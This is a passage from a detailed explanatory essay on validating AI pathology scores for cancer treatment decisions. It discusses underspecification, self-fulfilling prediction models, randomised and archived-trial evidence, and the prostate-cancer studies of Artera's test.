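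Buckner is equally wary of dismissing every inscrutable feature as an artefact. Some birds have four kinds of colour-detecting cell and see real contrasts in plumage that most people cannot. There is also little reason to think evolution equipped people to perceive everything that matters in complex scientific data.

Buckner suggests triangulation as one way to tell the two apart. Researchers apply very different methods to the same data and see whether the same feature appears. The tumour-fat feature passed a test of this kind when pathologists with microscopes described something very similar. However, different methods can all detect the same shortcut in the images, such as a chest drain, so agreement only rules out an artefact of one method.

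Another suggested test is to intervene on the feature and see whether the outcome changes. Buckner used to get migraine auras, a visual disturbance, while cycling through a particular forest on sunny days. The aura predicted the forest perfectly, but treating it would not have changed the forest. Buckner accepts that this test may be too strict for some sciences. It is too strict for treatment decisions, because a marker can identify the patients who benefit from a drug without causing the benefit.

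Even when a network succeeds because of features that hold across the data, people may lack the concepts to understand or even identify them. Boge (2024) calls this the "Actually Smart Hans" problem in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from its trainer. Researchers use the horse's name for the opposite case, in which a network succeeds by exploiting cues that won't hold elsewhere.

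Boge supports this with experiments in physics. In one, researchers trained a network called SciNet to predict a pendulum's future position from its past positions, without giving it any physical concepts. Two of the three numbers in its most compressed layer tracked the two constants in the pendulum equation, one for damping and one for the spring force. The researchers could recognise this because they already knew which constants to compare the numbers with. The gene studies of the prostate score had the same limitation, since they could match the score only to things researchers already knew how to measure.

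Boge presents the problem as something that could plausibly happen but documents no case of it. Accuracy alone would not reveal a case, because either kind of network gives the right answers as long as the usual cues are present.

### Models with equal scores that behave differently

Buckner links inscrutable features to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose that "grue" means green before some future date and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit both descriptions equally well, but the two descriptions predict different colours after that date. People favour "green" for reasons that are not in the data. A training program also selects among patterns that fit the data equally well, but it does so without people's reasons for preferring one.

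D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They illustrate this with a simulated epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of about

β − 1/D

where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long people stay infectious. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a β of 0.45 with a D of 4 days. Early case counts cannot distinguish such pairs, but the pairs imply different epidemics later. In the simulation, models that fitted the early data identically predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

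The team found the same problem in medical networks. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. The networks differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their AUCs were similar on the standard test images but varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The standard test had 3,712 images and the new camera set only 287, but a statistical comparison suggested that the smaller sample did not explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). Risk estimates from two of the networks were also about equally accurate for the four familiar camera types, but their accuracy differed markedly for the new one.

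Ten networks for classifying skin conditions also varied in how well they worked on different skin types. For one skin type, the variation was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), though D'Amour and colleagues treat this result as exploratory.

In an underspecified problem, a sound model and a fragile one get the same test score, and the developer ends up with one or the other by chance. Choosing the model with the best test result therefore does not help to avoid the fragile one. The problem with the pneumonia networks was different, because using the hospital as a shortcut raised the test score and so training favoured it.

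The choice between equally accurate models can affect individual patients even when the camera stays the same. If two models are each right about 80% of patients but are wrong about different people, they disagree about 40% of patients. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found such conflicts across several medical tasks, among models whose overall performance was statistically indistinguishable. Combining several models and giving no result for some patients made the predictions more accurate and stable. Developers can do this without identifying any feature. However, models that agree can still be wrong, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

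Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a network's past accuracy alone can never justify belief in its reliability. Test data may contain too few of the unusual cases that turn up in practice, and nobody can inspect networks well enough to discard the fragile ones. The argument is strongest when conditions change. For patients like those in a large external validation, a locked model's results are ordinary statistical evidence, as a blood test's would be. But that evidence applies only to the model tested, because a retrained version may reach the same average accuracy by using different features.

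### How an accurate model can make treatment worse

Using the model to choose treatments can harm patients even if the feature is real and the model predicts accurately everywhere, as *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows.

In one hypothetical example, a medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. The side effects are considerable, so the centre decides to treat only the patients who are likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited from it. They die sooner without it, which matches the model's prediction of short survival.

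This hypothetical example shows what happens to the model's accuracy when doctors withdraw treatment. Of 200 treated patients, 100 have a feature that the model associates with death. Doctors then stop treating patients with the feature.

| Who receives treatment | Survivors among 100 with the feature | Survivors among 100 without it | Overall survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40 | 80 | 60% | 0.71 |
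| Only patients without the feature | 20 | 80 | 50% | 0.80 |

The AUC measures how well the model ranks patients by risk. For a feature that is simply present or absent, it equals the average of two proportions:

AUC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Sensitivity is the share of deaths that occurred in patients with the feature, and specificity is the share of survivors without it. When everyone receives treatment, 80 patients die, 60 of whom have the feature, so sensitivity is 60/80 = 0.75. Of the 120 survivors, 80 lack the feature, so specificity is 80/120 = 0.67. The AUC is the average of the two, 0.71. After the change, 100 patients die, 80 of whom have the feature, and 80 of the 100 survivors lack it. Sensitivity, specificity and the AUC are then all 0.80.

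Twenty more patients die under the new policy. All 20 had the feature, so their deaths count as correct predictions. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better than before.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose a hospital starts in the second row of the table and uses the model to find untreated patients who need treatment. Moving to the first row saves 20 lives but lowers the AUC from 0.80 to 0.71. If the hospital then withdrew the model because it had become less accurate, the hospital would undo the benefit.

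Checking calibration, which means comparing predicted risks with actual outcomes, does not solve the problem either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then using it has not changed outcomes, because either treatment stayed the same or it changed only where it had no effect. In the example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with the feature, but only 20% survive after the change in treatment. The hospital could notice this discrepancy, but if it responded by updating the model to predict 20%, the discrepancy would disappear and the harmful policy would remain.

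The proofs use a simplified setting in which the feature is either present or absent, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. In simulations of this setting, the team found harmful policies with rising AUCs even when treatment effects were ordinary and did not differ greatly between the groups.

An unknown feature makes this kind of mistake harder to catch. In the radiotherapy example, an oncologist who knows that the model relies on tumour growth could object that fast-growing tumours respond well to radiation. An oncologist who sees only an unexplained score would have no reason to raise that objection. More accuracy on old records would not help, because all 200 patients in them received treatment, leaving no untreated group for comparison. The Deep-IO study of lung cancer has the same limitation.

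### Why randomisation can stand in for an explanation

A trial that assigns treatment by chance supplies the missing comparison. Suppose that researchers run one with 400 patients, half of whom have the feature, and get these invented results:

| Group | Survivors among 100 treated | Survivors among 100 untreated | Gain from treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the feature | 40 | 20 | 20 percentage points |
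| Without the feature | 80 | 78 | 2 percentage points |

The treatment mainly helps the patients with the feature, so the doctors in the earlier example withdrew it from the wrong group. The trial shows this even if nobody knows what the feature is.

The reason is that within each row, only chance decided who received treatment. The treated and untreated patients therefore have, on average, the same age, frailty, tumour biology and hospital, and are also alike in everything that nobody recorded. Let Y₁ be a patient's outcome with treatment, Y₀ the same patient's outcome without it, and S the patient's score group. Then

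E[Y | treated, S] − E[Y | untreated, S] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | S]

The left side is the difference researchers can expect to observe in a score group, and the right side is the average effect of treatment in that group. The two are equal whatever S measures, because random assignment is unrelated to Y₁, Y₀ and S.

A trial can correctly estimate how a drug's benefit differs between score groups even if the score S is an artefact. Suppose S only detects which scanner a hospital used, and the hospital with the older scanner gives better radiotherapy, so an additional drug helps its patients less. The drug's benefit would then differ between the score groups, and the trial would estimate that difference correctly for its own patients. The artefact may still matter for other uses of the score or in other populations.

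The argument holds only if the image dates from before treatment, because treatment could change the tissue. The software must also calculate the score in the same way for both arms. Finally, the model must be locked before researchers look at the outcomes of the patients they test it on, or it may have been fitted to chance differences between the arms.

The trial randomises the treatment and not the feature, so it cannot show that the feature causes the larger benefit. Removing the feature from a tumour might change nothing. A doctor choosing between two treatments for a patient like those in the trial does not need to know whether the feature causes the benefit.

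### What the trial leaves open

The result may be due to chance. In the invented trial, the gain from treatment differs by 18 percentage points between the groups, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 35 points. The risk of a chance result is greater when researchers try many scores. If they independently test 20 worthless scores, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to work.

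Strictly separating learning from testing controls this risk. *Selective randomization inference for subgroup effects with continuous biomarkers* (2025) treats any score that predicts treatment benefit as an "artificial biomarker", and shows how to use a single trial for both learning and testing. An algorithm learns a first score from a small group of patients and ranks the others by predicted benefit. It then reveals the outcomes of those with the lowest predicted benefit, adds them to the training data, updates the score and repeats. The final test uses only patients whose outcomes played no part in training the score, which controls the rate of false alarms.

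A feature may be statistically associated with the treatment effect and still be a poor guide to decisions. *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Treatment Personalization in Clinical Trials* (2026) re-analysed a randomised trial in ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease. Features from endoscopy, in which doctors view the bowel with a camera, were strongly associated with how much patients gained from treatment. But using these features to choose treatments for patients held out of the training data made the choices worse. The features seemed to reflect the severity of the disease rather than reliably predict benefit. The analysis covered only certain endoscopic scores, so others might do better.

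Knowing how a feature works would help researchers judge whether a finding is due to chance. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in benefit and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If one in ten of the scores that researchers test is truly predictive, about 64% of the positive results are genuine. If good biological reasons raise the proportion of truly predictive scores to one in two, about 94% are genuine. In the colitis trial, guiding treatment by disease severity made decisions worse even though it sounds sensible, so a plausible reason is not necessarily a good one.

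Knowing the mechanism would also help when a clinic's conditions differ from those of the trial. Duede compares networks with instruments such as the mercury thermometer, which works by a known physical process. Because people understand that process, they have reason to trust a thermometer in places where nobody has checked it, and to expect it to fail once the mercury freezes. The trial provides no similar basis for predicting where a score based on an unknown feature will work or fail.

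A new scanner might blur a fine texture or shift the colours, which could change some patients' results from positive to negative. Researchers can check for this without understanding the feature, by scanning the same slides on the old and new scanners and comparing the results. If they knew that the feature was, for example, tumour cells touching fat, they could also predict which changes in image quality would matter.

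It is harder to know whether the result applies to a different population. The score may work in the trial because it correlates with something else that determines the benefit, such as the quality of a hospital's radiotherapy, and that correlation may not hold in another country. Comparing patients' ages and tumour stages would not reveal this, because the two populations could match on everything recorded and still differ in whatever made the score work. Someone who knew the mechanism would know which conditions had to be the same in both populations.

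A trial estimates the benefit of one drug, given for a certain time alongside the radiotherapy of its day, and that benefit can change as treatments change. If better radiotherapy cures more of the patients with a positive score, the drug will add less benefit. When a feature is a known drug target, such as the oestrogen receptor in breast cancer, doctors have some reason to expect that a new drug that blocks the same receptor will help the same patients. They have no such reason with an unexplained score, so researchers would need new randomised evidence. In a disease where metastases take ten years to appear, treatment may have changed again before that evidence is available.

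## Randomised trials re-analysed with stored images: the prostate cancer test

Researchers can get randomised evidence about a score from a suitable trial that has already finished, if the biopsy slides were kept. They scan the slides, run a locked model on them and divide the patients into score groups. Within each group, they compare the patients assigned to the treatment with those who were not. Randomisation makes this comparison as fair as it would be in a new trial, and the outcomes, which may have taken 15 years to appear, are already on file.

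The main evidence for the hormone-therapy test comes from a study of this kind. The test's developers have since taken part in similar studies of two other treatment decisions in prostate cancer.

### When an old trial can be trusted

Simon, Paik and Hayes (2009), in *Use of Archived Specimens in Evaluation of Prognostic and Predictive Biomarkers*, call this kind of re-analysis a "prospective–retrospective" study. They argue that most retrospective marker studies are unreliable because doctors chose the treatments and researchers tried many analyses without a written plan, not because the samples are old. Using slides from a randomised trial removes the first problem, and researchers can avoid the second by fixing their plan before they test any samples.

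A new trial designed around the marker is still better, but it is slow. TAILORx and MINDACT, two trials of gene tests meant to show which women with breast cancer can skip chemotherapy, each needed many thousands of patients and nearly ten years to produce a first result. Simon and colleagues point out that a test may be obsolete by then. They set four conditions for relying on an archive instead:

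1. The archive holds usable tissue from enough patients, with two-thirds as a rough minimum, and these patients resemble the others in the trial.
2. The test gives nearly the same results on stored tissue as on fresh tissue, and the people who run it do not know the patients' outcomes.
3. The researchers finish their analysis plan before running the test, and the plan covers a single test whose formula and cut-off are already fixed.
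4. At least one more study, using the same test on samples from a similar trial, confirms the result.

In their grading system, one archived study that meets the first three conditions provides level II evidence. A second study with consistent results raises this to level I, which they consider enough to change practice.

Hayes had seen why the fourth condition matters. He and other colleagues had tested nearly 1,500 stored samples from a randomised breast cancer trial. Women whose tumours had oestrogen receptors but not too much HER2, a large group, did not appear to benefit from adding the drug paclitaxel to their chemotherapy, but a separate trial of similar design did not confirm this. The same kind of study succeeded in bowel cancer, where tests on samples from large randomised trials confirmed that drugs such as cetuximab do not help patients whose tumours have a mutation in the gene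 KRAS.

Old trials are also often too small to compare treatment effects between groups. Suppose a trial estimates a drug's average effect with variance V. If half the patients are marker-positive, the estimate for each half has variance 2V, because it uses half as many patients. The difference between the two estimates then has variance 2V + 2V = 4V. Detecting a difference between groups as large as the average effect would therefore take four times as many patients as detecting the average effect.

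### A model trained on two separate trials

Spratt and colleagues had slides from five North American trials of radiotherapy for prostate cancer, run by the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group (RTOG). They used four trials for training and kept the fifth, RTOG 9408, for validation. They trained the image network with 200 passes over more than 2.5 million patches of tissue.

The second stage, which learned to predict the benefit of ADT, used only two of the four trials, because the other two had enrolled mostly high-risk men. All 1,050 men from RTOG 0126 had radiotherapy without ADT, and all 974 from RTOG 9910 had radiotherapy with it. In simplified form, the "delta" score is

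delta(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

where x is a man's image features and clinical values, r₀ is the risk of metastasis learned from the trial without ADT, and r₁ is the risk learned from the trial with it. The difference includes the effect of ADT, but also anything else that differed between the trials.

A difference between the trials could mislead the model if it was linked to something in the image. Suppose images with a certain tissue texture came mostly from hospitals that gave poor radiotherapy in RTOG 0126 but good radiotherapy in RTOG 9910. Men with this texture would have more metastases in the trial without ADT, and the model would wrongly learn that ADT helps them. A difference that was the same for every man would do little harm, since it would raise or lower all the scores together.

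The choice of cut-off could also mislead. The team set aside 40% of the 2,024 men as a tuning set. They chose the 67th percentile because it gave the largest difference in treatment effect between men in the tuning set who tested positive and those who tested negative, while keeping both groups a useful size. A cut-off chosen this way will usually look better in the patients used to choose it than in others.

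RTOG 9408 deals with both problems because it randomly assigned men to radiotherapy alone or radiotherapy with four months of ADT. Men with the misleading texture would be about equally common in both arms, and ADT would help them no more than anyone else. If the model had learned only differences between the training trials, men who tested positive and men who tested negative in RTOG 9408 should have gained about the same from ADT, apart from chance. A test made useless by confounding in its training data would therefore pass a randomised validation only by chance.

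### Metastases in the validation trial

The validation included 1,594 men, 806 assigned to radiotherapy alone and 788 to radiotherapy with ADT. Half had been followed for at least 14.9 years. The model classed 543 of the 1,594 men (34%) as positive, close to the 33% expected from the cut-off, so the scores had not shifted much between the training trials and this one. The table shows the estimated risks at 15 years.

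| Outcome and test result | Radiotherapy alone | Radiotherapy plus ADT | Difference (percentage points) | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant metastasis, positive | 14.4% | 4.0% | 10.5 | 0.34 (0.19–0.63) |
| Distant metastasis, negative | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.5 | 0.92 (0.59–1.43) |
| Death from prostate cancer, positive | 12.7% | 2.6% | 10.2 | 0.28 (0.14–0.57) |
| Death from prostate cancer, negative | 6.5% | 5.3% | 1.2 | 0.74 (0.45–1.22) |

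An interaction test compares the two hazard ratios for metastasis directly. Dividing 0.34 by 0.92 gives a ratio of 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.78, calculated from the widths of the two intervals. The P value is about 0.01, so if the score were unrelated to the benefit of ADT, a difference at least this large would occur in about 1 in 100 trials. This is fairly strong evidence that the benefit differs between the groups. The size of the difference is much less certain, because only about 50 men in the positive group developed metastases.

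The model also identified a group of men who benefited more from ADT, not just men at high risk. Across the whole trial, ADT reduced the rate of metastasis by 36%. If that reduction had been the same in both groups, ADT would have prevented about 5 metastases per 100 positive men and 2.6 per 100 negative men. The observed figures were 10.5 and 0.5.

Among men who received radiotherapy alone, those who tested positive had nearly twice the rate of metastasis of those who tested negative (hazard ratio 1.93). Among men who also received ADT, the rate was if anything lower in those who tested positive (hazard ratio 0.72, with an interval from 0.39 to 1.34).

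Doctors could not easily have identified the positive men from ordinary measurements. Positive and negative men had similar blood levels of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), tumour stages and risk categories. A Gleason score of 7 was slightly less common in positive men (24%) than in negative men (30%), although current practice treats a higher Gleason score as a reason to add ADT.

### Metastases missed per 1,000 men

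The purpose of the test is largely to spare negative men the side effects of ADT, so the result for negative men matters most. Suppose that 1,000 men like those in RTOG 9408 have radiotherapy. About 340 would be positive and 660 negative. If all of them received ADT, it would prevent about

340 × 0.105 + 660 × 0.005 ≈ 36 + 3 = 39

metastases over 15 years. Treating only the positive men would prevent 36. The other 660 would avoid ADT, and about 3 of them would develop a metastasis that ADT would have prevented.

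But the 95% confidence interval for the benefit in negative men runs from −2.8 to 3.7 percentage points. At the upper end, the policy would fail to prevent about 24 metastases, or one for every 27 men spared ADT instead of one for every 200. If negative men gained the average relative benefit, which the data also allow, it would fail to prevent about 17. At the lower end, ADT would cause about 18 metastases in these men, which is hard to believe because it reduced metastases in the trial as a whole.

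The estimate is slightly less favourable for prostate cancer deaths. ADT reduced these by 1.2 percentage points in men who tested negative, so treating only those who tested positive would mean about 8 more deaths per 1,000 men. This figure is also very uncertain.

Spratt and colleagues conclude that the majority of intermediate-risk men "did not benefit from ADT treatment". The trial supports a weaker claim, that the average benefit in men who tested negative was probably small. A man who dreads the side effects might decline ADT even if it had a 1 in 27 chance of preventing a metastasis, while another might want it even if the chance were 1 in 200. Both would need to know that the test cannot yet be used to determine which number is closer to the truth.

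### No difference in overall survival

The team also looked at metastasis-free survival, which counts a metastasis or a death from any cause as an event, and overall survival. They did not find that the benefit of ADT on either outcome differed between men who tested positive and those who tested negative (interaction P values of 0.31 and 0.23).

They reply that these outcomes are unsuited to developing a test for localised prostate cancer. The men had a median age of 71 when they joined, and 78% of the deaths were from causes other than prostate cancer. Only 12% of the events in the analysis of metastasis-free survival were metastases.

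If ADT prevented two-thirds of the metastases in a group where metastases made up 12% of all events, and left the other events unchanged, total events would fall by only 8%. In a group where ADT did nothing, the total would stay the same. A trial of 1,594 men could easily miss this difference, so the result is compatible with the test working as intended.

However, researchers use these broader outcomes because they also capture harm. If ADT caused some deaths from heart disease, the results for metastasis and prostate cancer deaths would not include them. RTOG 9408 is good evidence that the score helps identify whose metastases ADT can prevent, but it does not show that choosing treatment by the score helps men live longer.

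### How the study measures up

The study easily meets the first condition. It included 81% of the trial's 1,974 men. The 380 without usable slides had somewhat lower PSA levels, and a slightly higher proportion of them were Black, but they were split almost equally between the two arms. About a fifth of the men in the validation were Black, too few to check the model's performance in them separately.

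The evidence on the second condition is less complete. The people who scanned the slides did not know the outcomes, but they used only one model of scanner, so the trial provides no evidence about slides scanned on other equipment. *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer*, a 2026 review, raises this concern about archived trials in general, and calls the prostate studies promising but "not yet fully deployment-ready".

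On the third condition, the team locked a single model with a fixed cut-off before the validation. It then gave the model to two "independent biostatisticians", but the paper lists both of them as working for Artera, the company that sells the test. Artera also paid for part of the study, and several of its other staff were authors. Randomisation and a locked model leave less room for bias than there is in most studies, but analysts still make choices, such as which patients to exclude. Spratt and colleagues say other researchers can request the data, so an outside group could repeat the analysis.

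The fourth condition requires a second trial, and without one the evidence stays at level II. A second trial would also help show whether the result still applies, since the men in RTOG 9408 were treated before doctors began using advanced molecular scans to look for small metastases.

RTOG 0815 would be a natural choice, because it randomly assigned men with intermediate-risk cancer to higher-dose radiotherapy with or without short-term ADT. The Cancer Letter's *Decipher prostate test predicts benefit from adding hormone therapy to radiation* (2026) describes an analysis of this trial in which a gene test, Decipher, predicted which men were more likely to benefit from ADT. NRG Oncology (2026), now responsible for the RTOG trials, lists the gene study in its programme for a radiotherapy conference in September, but no study of the image test in RTOG 0815. Running the image test on biopsies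 from the same men could provide the missing confirmation, and would show how often the two tests would lead to different treatment recommendations.

### Twenty-four more months of ADT

Men with high-risk cancer usually receive ADT for much longer, so doctors and patients must decide when to stop it. Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Digital Pathology Biomarker*, tested a second model that predicts who benefits from 28 months of ADT instead of 4. They validated it on 1,192 men from RTOG 9202, a trial that had randomly assigned men to one of these durations. Median follow-up was 17.2 years.

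The model classed 66% of the men as positive. In these men, the longer treatment reduced the rate of metastasis by almost half (hazard ratio 0.55, confidence interval 0.41 to 0.73) and lowered the 15-year risk by 14 percentage points. In the 407 negative men, the hazard ratio was 1.06 and the 15-year risk was the same with either treatment. The interaction P value was 0.04, meaning that a score unrelated to the benefit would show a difference at least this large in about one in 25 trials. This evidence is weaker than that for short-term ADT.

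Armstrong and colleagues conclude that about a third of men with high-risk cancer "could safely be spared" the additional 24 months. "Safely" is too strong, because the confidence interval for the hazard ratio in men who tested negative runs from 0.61 to 1.84. In the trial as a whole, the longer treatment reduced metastases by 36% (hazard ratio 0.64). The data are therefore compatible with men who tested negative benefiting as much as the average man in the trial or not at all.

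The model is also strongly prognostic. Men who tested positive had 2.35 times the rate of metastasis of men who tested negative, whichever treatment they received. A doctor could reasonably prioritise positive men for that reason alone, as with the invented Marker B in the opening section, but the claim that negative men gain nothing depends on the interaction between test result and treatment.

The developers had also used slides from this trial, RTOG 9202, to help train the image network for their earlier short-term test. RTOG 9408, which they had used to validate that test, was now one of the six training trials, according to UroToday's *ASCO 2023* (2023). Swapping the trials is legitimate as long as no outcomes from the validation trial are used to train the model being tested, and UroToday reports that the team locked the model before validation. But Simon and colleagues warn that each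 additional marker tested on the same archive is another chance of a false positive.

### Abiraterone

Abiraterone stops the body from making testosterone, including inside the tumour. Doctors add it to long-term ADT for men whose cancer is at very high risk of spreading. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Prediction of Abiraterone Efficacy* (Parker, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,137 such men from two randomised trials in STAMPEDE, a large programme of prostate cancer trials coordinated in Britain. Of these men, 583 received long-term ADT, and the other 554 received abiraterone as well. In one of the two trials, the men given abiraterone also took a similar drug, enzalutamide.

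This study used Artera's prognostic model, which, unlike the models in the other two studies, had not been trained to predict benefit. The researchers asked whether the quarter of men with the highest scores also responded better to abiraterone.

The treatment reduced metastases and deaths by about half in the 268 men with the highest scores (hazard ratio 0.47, interval 0.31 to 0.70). In the other 869, the hazard ratio was 0.83 (interval 0.63 to 1.09). The interaction P value was 0.02. According to OncoDaily's *STAMPEDE Updates*, the result was similar whether or not the cancer had reached nearby lymph nodes. Clinical risk factors alone did not identify who benefited more, and the image features accounted for 77.4% of the model's ability to do so.

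The difference looks smaller for deaths alone. *ASCO 2025* (2025), the Institute of Cancer Research's announcement of the first results, gives the risk of death after five years. The table shows these figures beside those for metastasis-free survival.

| Event within five years | Score group | ADT alone | ADT plus abiraterone | Events prevented per 100 men | Risk with abiraterone ÷ risk without |
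|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metastasis or death | Highest quarter | 38% | 19% | 19 | 0.50 |
| Metastasis or death | Others | 18% | 16% | 2 | 0.89 |
| Death | Highest quarter | 17% | 9% | 8 | 0.53 |
| Death | Others | 7% | 4% | 3 | 0.57 |

The relative effect of abiraterone on metastasis or death clearly differs between the groups. Its relative effect on death alone is almost the same, and men with high scores gain more mainly because their risk of dying is higher. The pattern was the same for marker B. The percentages are rounded, so the last ratio is imprecise, but a fall from 7% to 4% is weak support for the institute's conclusion that these men "would therefore benefit from standard therapy alone". The institute says the difference was neither statistically nor clinically significant, but many patients would consider 3 fewer deaths per 100 men important if the difference were real.

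The calculation used for short-term ADT can also estimate the possible harm from withholding abiraterone. About 760 of every 1,000 men would fall into the lower-scoring group. If abiraterone prevents 2 events per 100 of these men, withholding it would allow about 15 additional metastases or deaths within five years. At the end of the confidence interval most favourable to abiraterone, a hazard ratio of 0.63 would raise five-year metastasis-free survival from 82% to about 88%, and withholding the drug would allow nearly 50 additional events.

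The pattern across outcomes also differs from that in RTOG 9408, where the score identified who benefited when the team counted metastases, but not when it counted metastasis-free survival or deaths from any cause. In STAMPEDE, OncoDaily reports a difference in benefit for metastasis-free survival, overall survival and prostate cancer deaths, but not for the time to distant metastasis. This may be partly because men with very high-risk cancer are more likely to die of it, so their overall survival depends more on the cancer. But that does not explain why the difference was missing for metastasis, the outcome the developers had relied on in the other two studies. With a median follow-up of 6.1 years, there may have been too few metastases to show a difference, or the difference in metastasis-free survival may be partly due to chance.

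Parker, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of a digital pathology-based multimodal artificial intelligence-derived prognostic model*, had already applied the score to 3,167 men from four STAMPEDE trials, including the two abiraterone trials. They noticed "on ad-hoc inspection" that the highest quarter had the greatest risk of dying from prostate cancer. If the 2026 cut-off came from this observation, the researchers chose it partly by looking at outcomes in the same men. This alone would be unlikely to create the interaction, because they were looking at prognosis and not at the response to abiraterone, but the third condition is meant to avoid such doubts. The 2025 study also had complete data for only 61% of eligible men, below the suggested two-thirds.

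UroToday's *ASCO 2025* (2025) describes the first abiraterone analysis as an attempt "to explore" whether the score could identify men who benefit. The team set its hypothesis and method before looking at outcomes, according to OncoDaily, but did not plan the sample size. Artera developed the model and helped fund the research. Academics in London led the work, but the second author of the 2026 paper, Huei-Chung Huang, was one of the two Artera statisticians who had validated the 2023 model.

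The three studies do not confirm one another in the sense that Simon and colleagues require, because each tests a different decision and no two use the same score to predict the same benefit. Together they make it more likely that prostate biopsies contain information about the response to hormone treatment, which fits the links between the prognostic score and tumour biology described earlier. But a man deciding whether to have four months of ADT still has to rely mainly on RTOG 9408.

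### Breast and bowel cancer

Breast cancer researchers have the archives to do the same. The TAILORx team has developed an AI test for early breast cancer, but ECOG-ACRIN's *A new AI-powered test offers more accurate prediction of breast cancer recurrence* (2026) presents it as a way to predict recurrence. This prognostic use does not show who benefits from chemotherapy.

*Prediction of benefit from docetaxel chemotherapy for HR-positive breast cancer*, a study of gene tests, shows how to keep the analysis more independent. It used stored samples from PACS-01, a randomised French trial. The laboratory researchers did not know which treatment the women had received or what had happened to them. Statisticians at UNICANCER, a French network of cancer centres, wrote the analysis plan and carried it out. Developers of image tests could use the same arrangement with little extra effort, since they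 need only hand over a list of scores.

The KRAS result in bowel cancer shows that archived trials can settle which patients a drug will not help. The tumour-fat feature found by the Graz network would be a good candidate for such a study. Pathologists could score the feature, without using the network, on slides from a finished trial that randomly assigned patients to surgery with or without chemotherapy. The scores could show whether patients with the feature gain more from chemotherapy.

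## Prospective trials and use in clinics

In the re-analysed trials, no doctor saw the score before choosing a treatment. Prospective studies test new patients and follow them, so they can measure whether doctors and patients act on the score and whether today's slides give the same kind of scores as old ones. Several such studies of Artera's test are under way, and one has published interim results on what men decide after seeing their score. No randomised trial that uses an image score to guide prostate cancer treatment has reported results.

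### Two ways to randomise

In a marker-stratified trial, researchers test every patient, then randomly assign treatments within each marker group. If they compare the same two treatments in every group, the trial can show whether the benefit differs between groups. The analysis of RTOG 9408 had the same aim but used stored slides. A marker-stratified trial shows little about how doctors would use the test, because the protocol determines who receives which treatment.

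A test-guided trial randomises patients to care with or without the test. Doctors in the first arm use the result to choose a treatment, so the comparison covers everything from the scan to the patient's final decision. A hospital considering whether to buy a test faces a similar choice. However, a worthless marker can do well in such a trial. If doctors are overusing a drug, a test that labelled 85% of patients "negative" at random would reduce side effects, which would count as a success in the trial.

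Test-guided trials also need many patients, because most would receive the same treatment either way. If the test changes treatment for a share q of patients and changes the outcome by d in those patients, the difference between the arms is qd. The number of patients needed is roughly proportional to 1/(qd)². In an Australian study of Artera's test, q was 0.275. At that rate, a test-guided trial would need about 13 times as many men as a trial that randomised only those whose treatment the test would change.

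### The trials that use the prostate score

PROSTATE-IQ is a trial for men whose PSA has risen after surgery to remove the prostate and who are about to have radiotherapy. In *Randomized PROSTATE-IQ Trial to Reduce ADT Treatment Burden*, Hoffman, Nguyen and colleagues describe grouping the men partly by Artera's score and then randomising them within each group. The trial compares drugs including apalutamide, which blocks the action of testosterone instead of lowering its level.

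| Group | Who enters it | Treatments compared, alongside radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Men with a low AI score | 6 months of ADT, or 6 months of apalutamide |
| Higher risk | Men with a high AI score, a PSA above 0.5 ng/ml or cancer in the lymph nodes | 24 months of ADT, or 6 months of ADT plus apalutamide |

The two groups compare different treatments, so the trial cannot test whether the score is predictive, despite its resemblance to a marker-stratified trial. Men with low scores might tolerate apalutamide better than ADT, but the trial cannot show whether the same is true of men with high scores. Everyone in the lower-risk group receives hormone treatment, so the trial also cannot show whether men with low scores can safely skip it.

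The main outcome is fatigue, according to the registry entry, M.D. Anderson Cancer Center's *PROSTATE-IQ*. The men report their own fatigue and know which drug they are taking. The trial will also record metastases and deaths, but it is small for measuring these. Hoffman and colleagues planned 220 men in each group, whereas the registry lists 120 in total, or about 30 per arm. M.D. Anderson was still recruiting in April 2026, and Targeted Oncology's *Phase 3 Trial of the ArteraAI Prostate Test Begins Enrollment* gives June 2027 as the completion date for the main measurements.

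Two larger trials use the gene test Decipher in a similar way. Jason Efstathiou, a radiation oncologist at Harvard, described them in a talk covered in UroToday's *APCCC 2026* (2026). PREDICT-RT, for high-risk cancer, finished recruiting in August 2025. GUIDANCE, for unfavourable intermediate-risk cancer, is still enrolling and has distant metastasis as its main outcome. Both test less treatment in men with low scores and more in men with high scores. They also compare different treatments in different groups, so they share the first limitation of PROSTATE-IQ. But they can show directly how much men with low scores lose by having less treatment. RTOG 9408 left that question unanswered for men with a negative result on the image test, and no comparable trial has yet addressed it.

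### A gene marker tested prospectively

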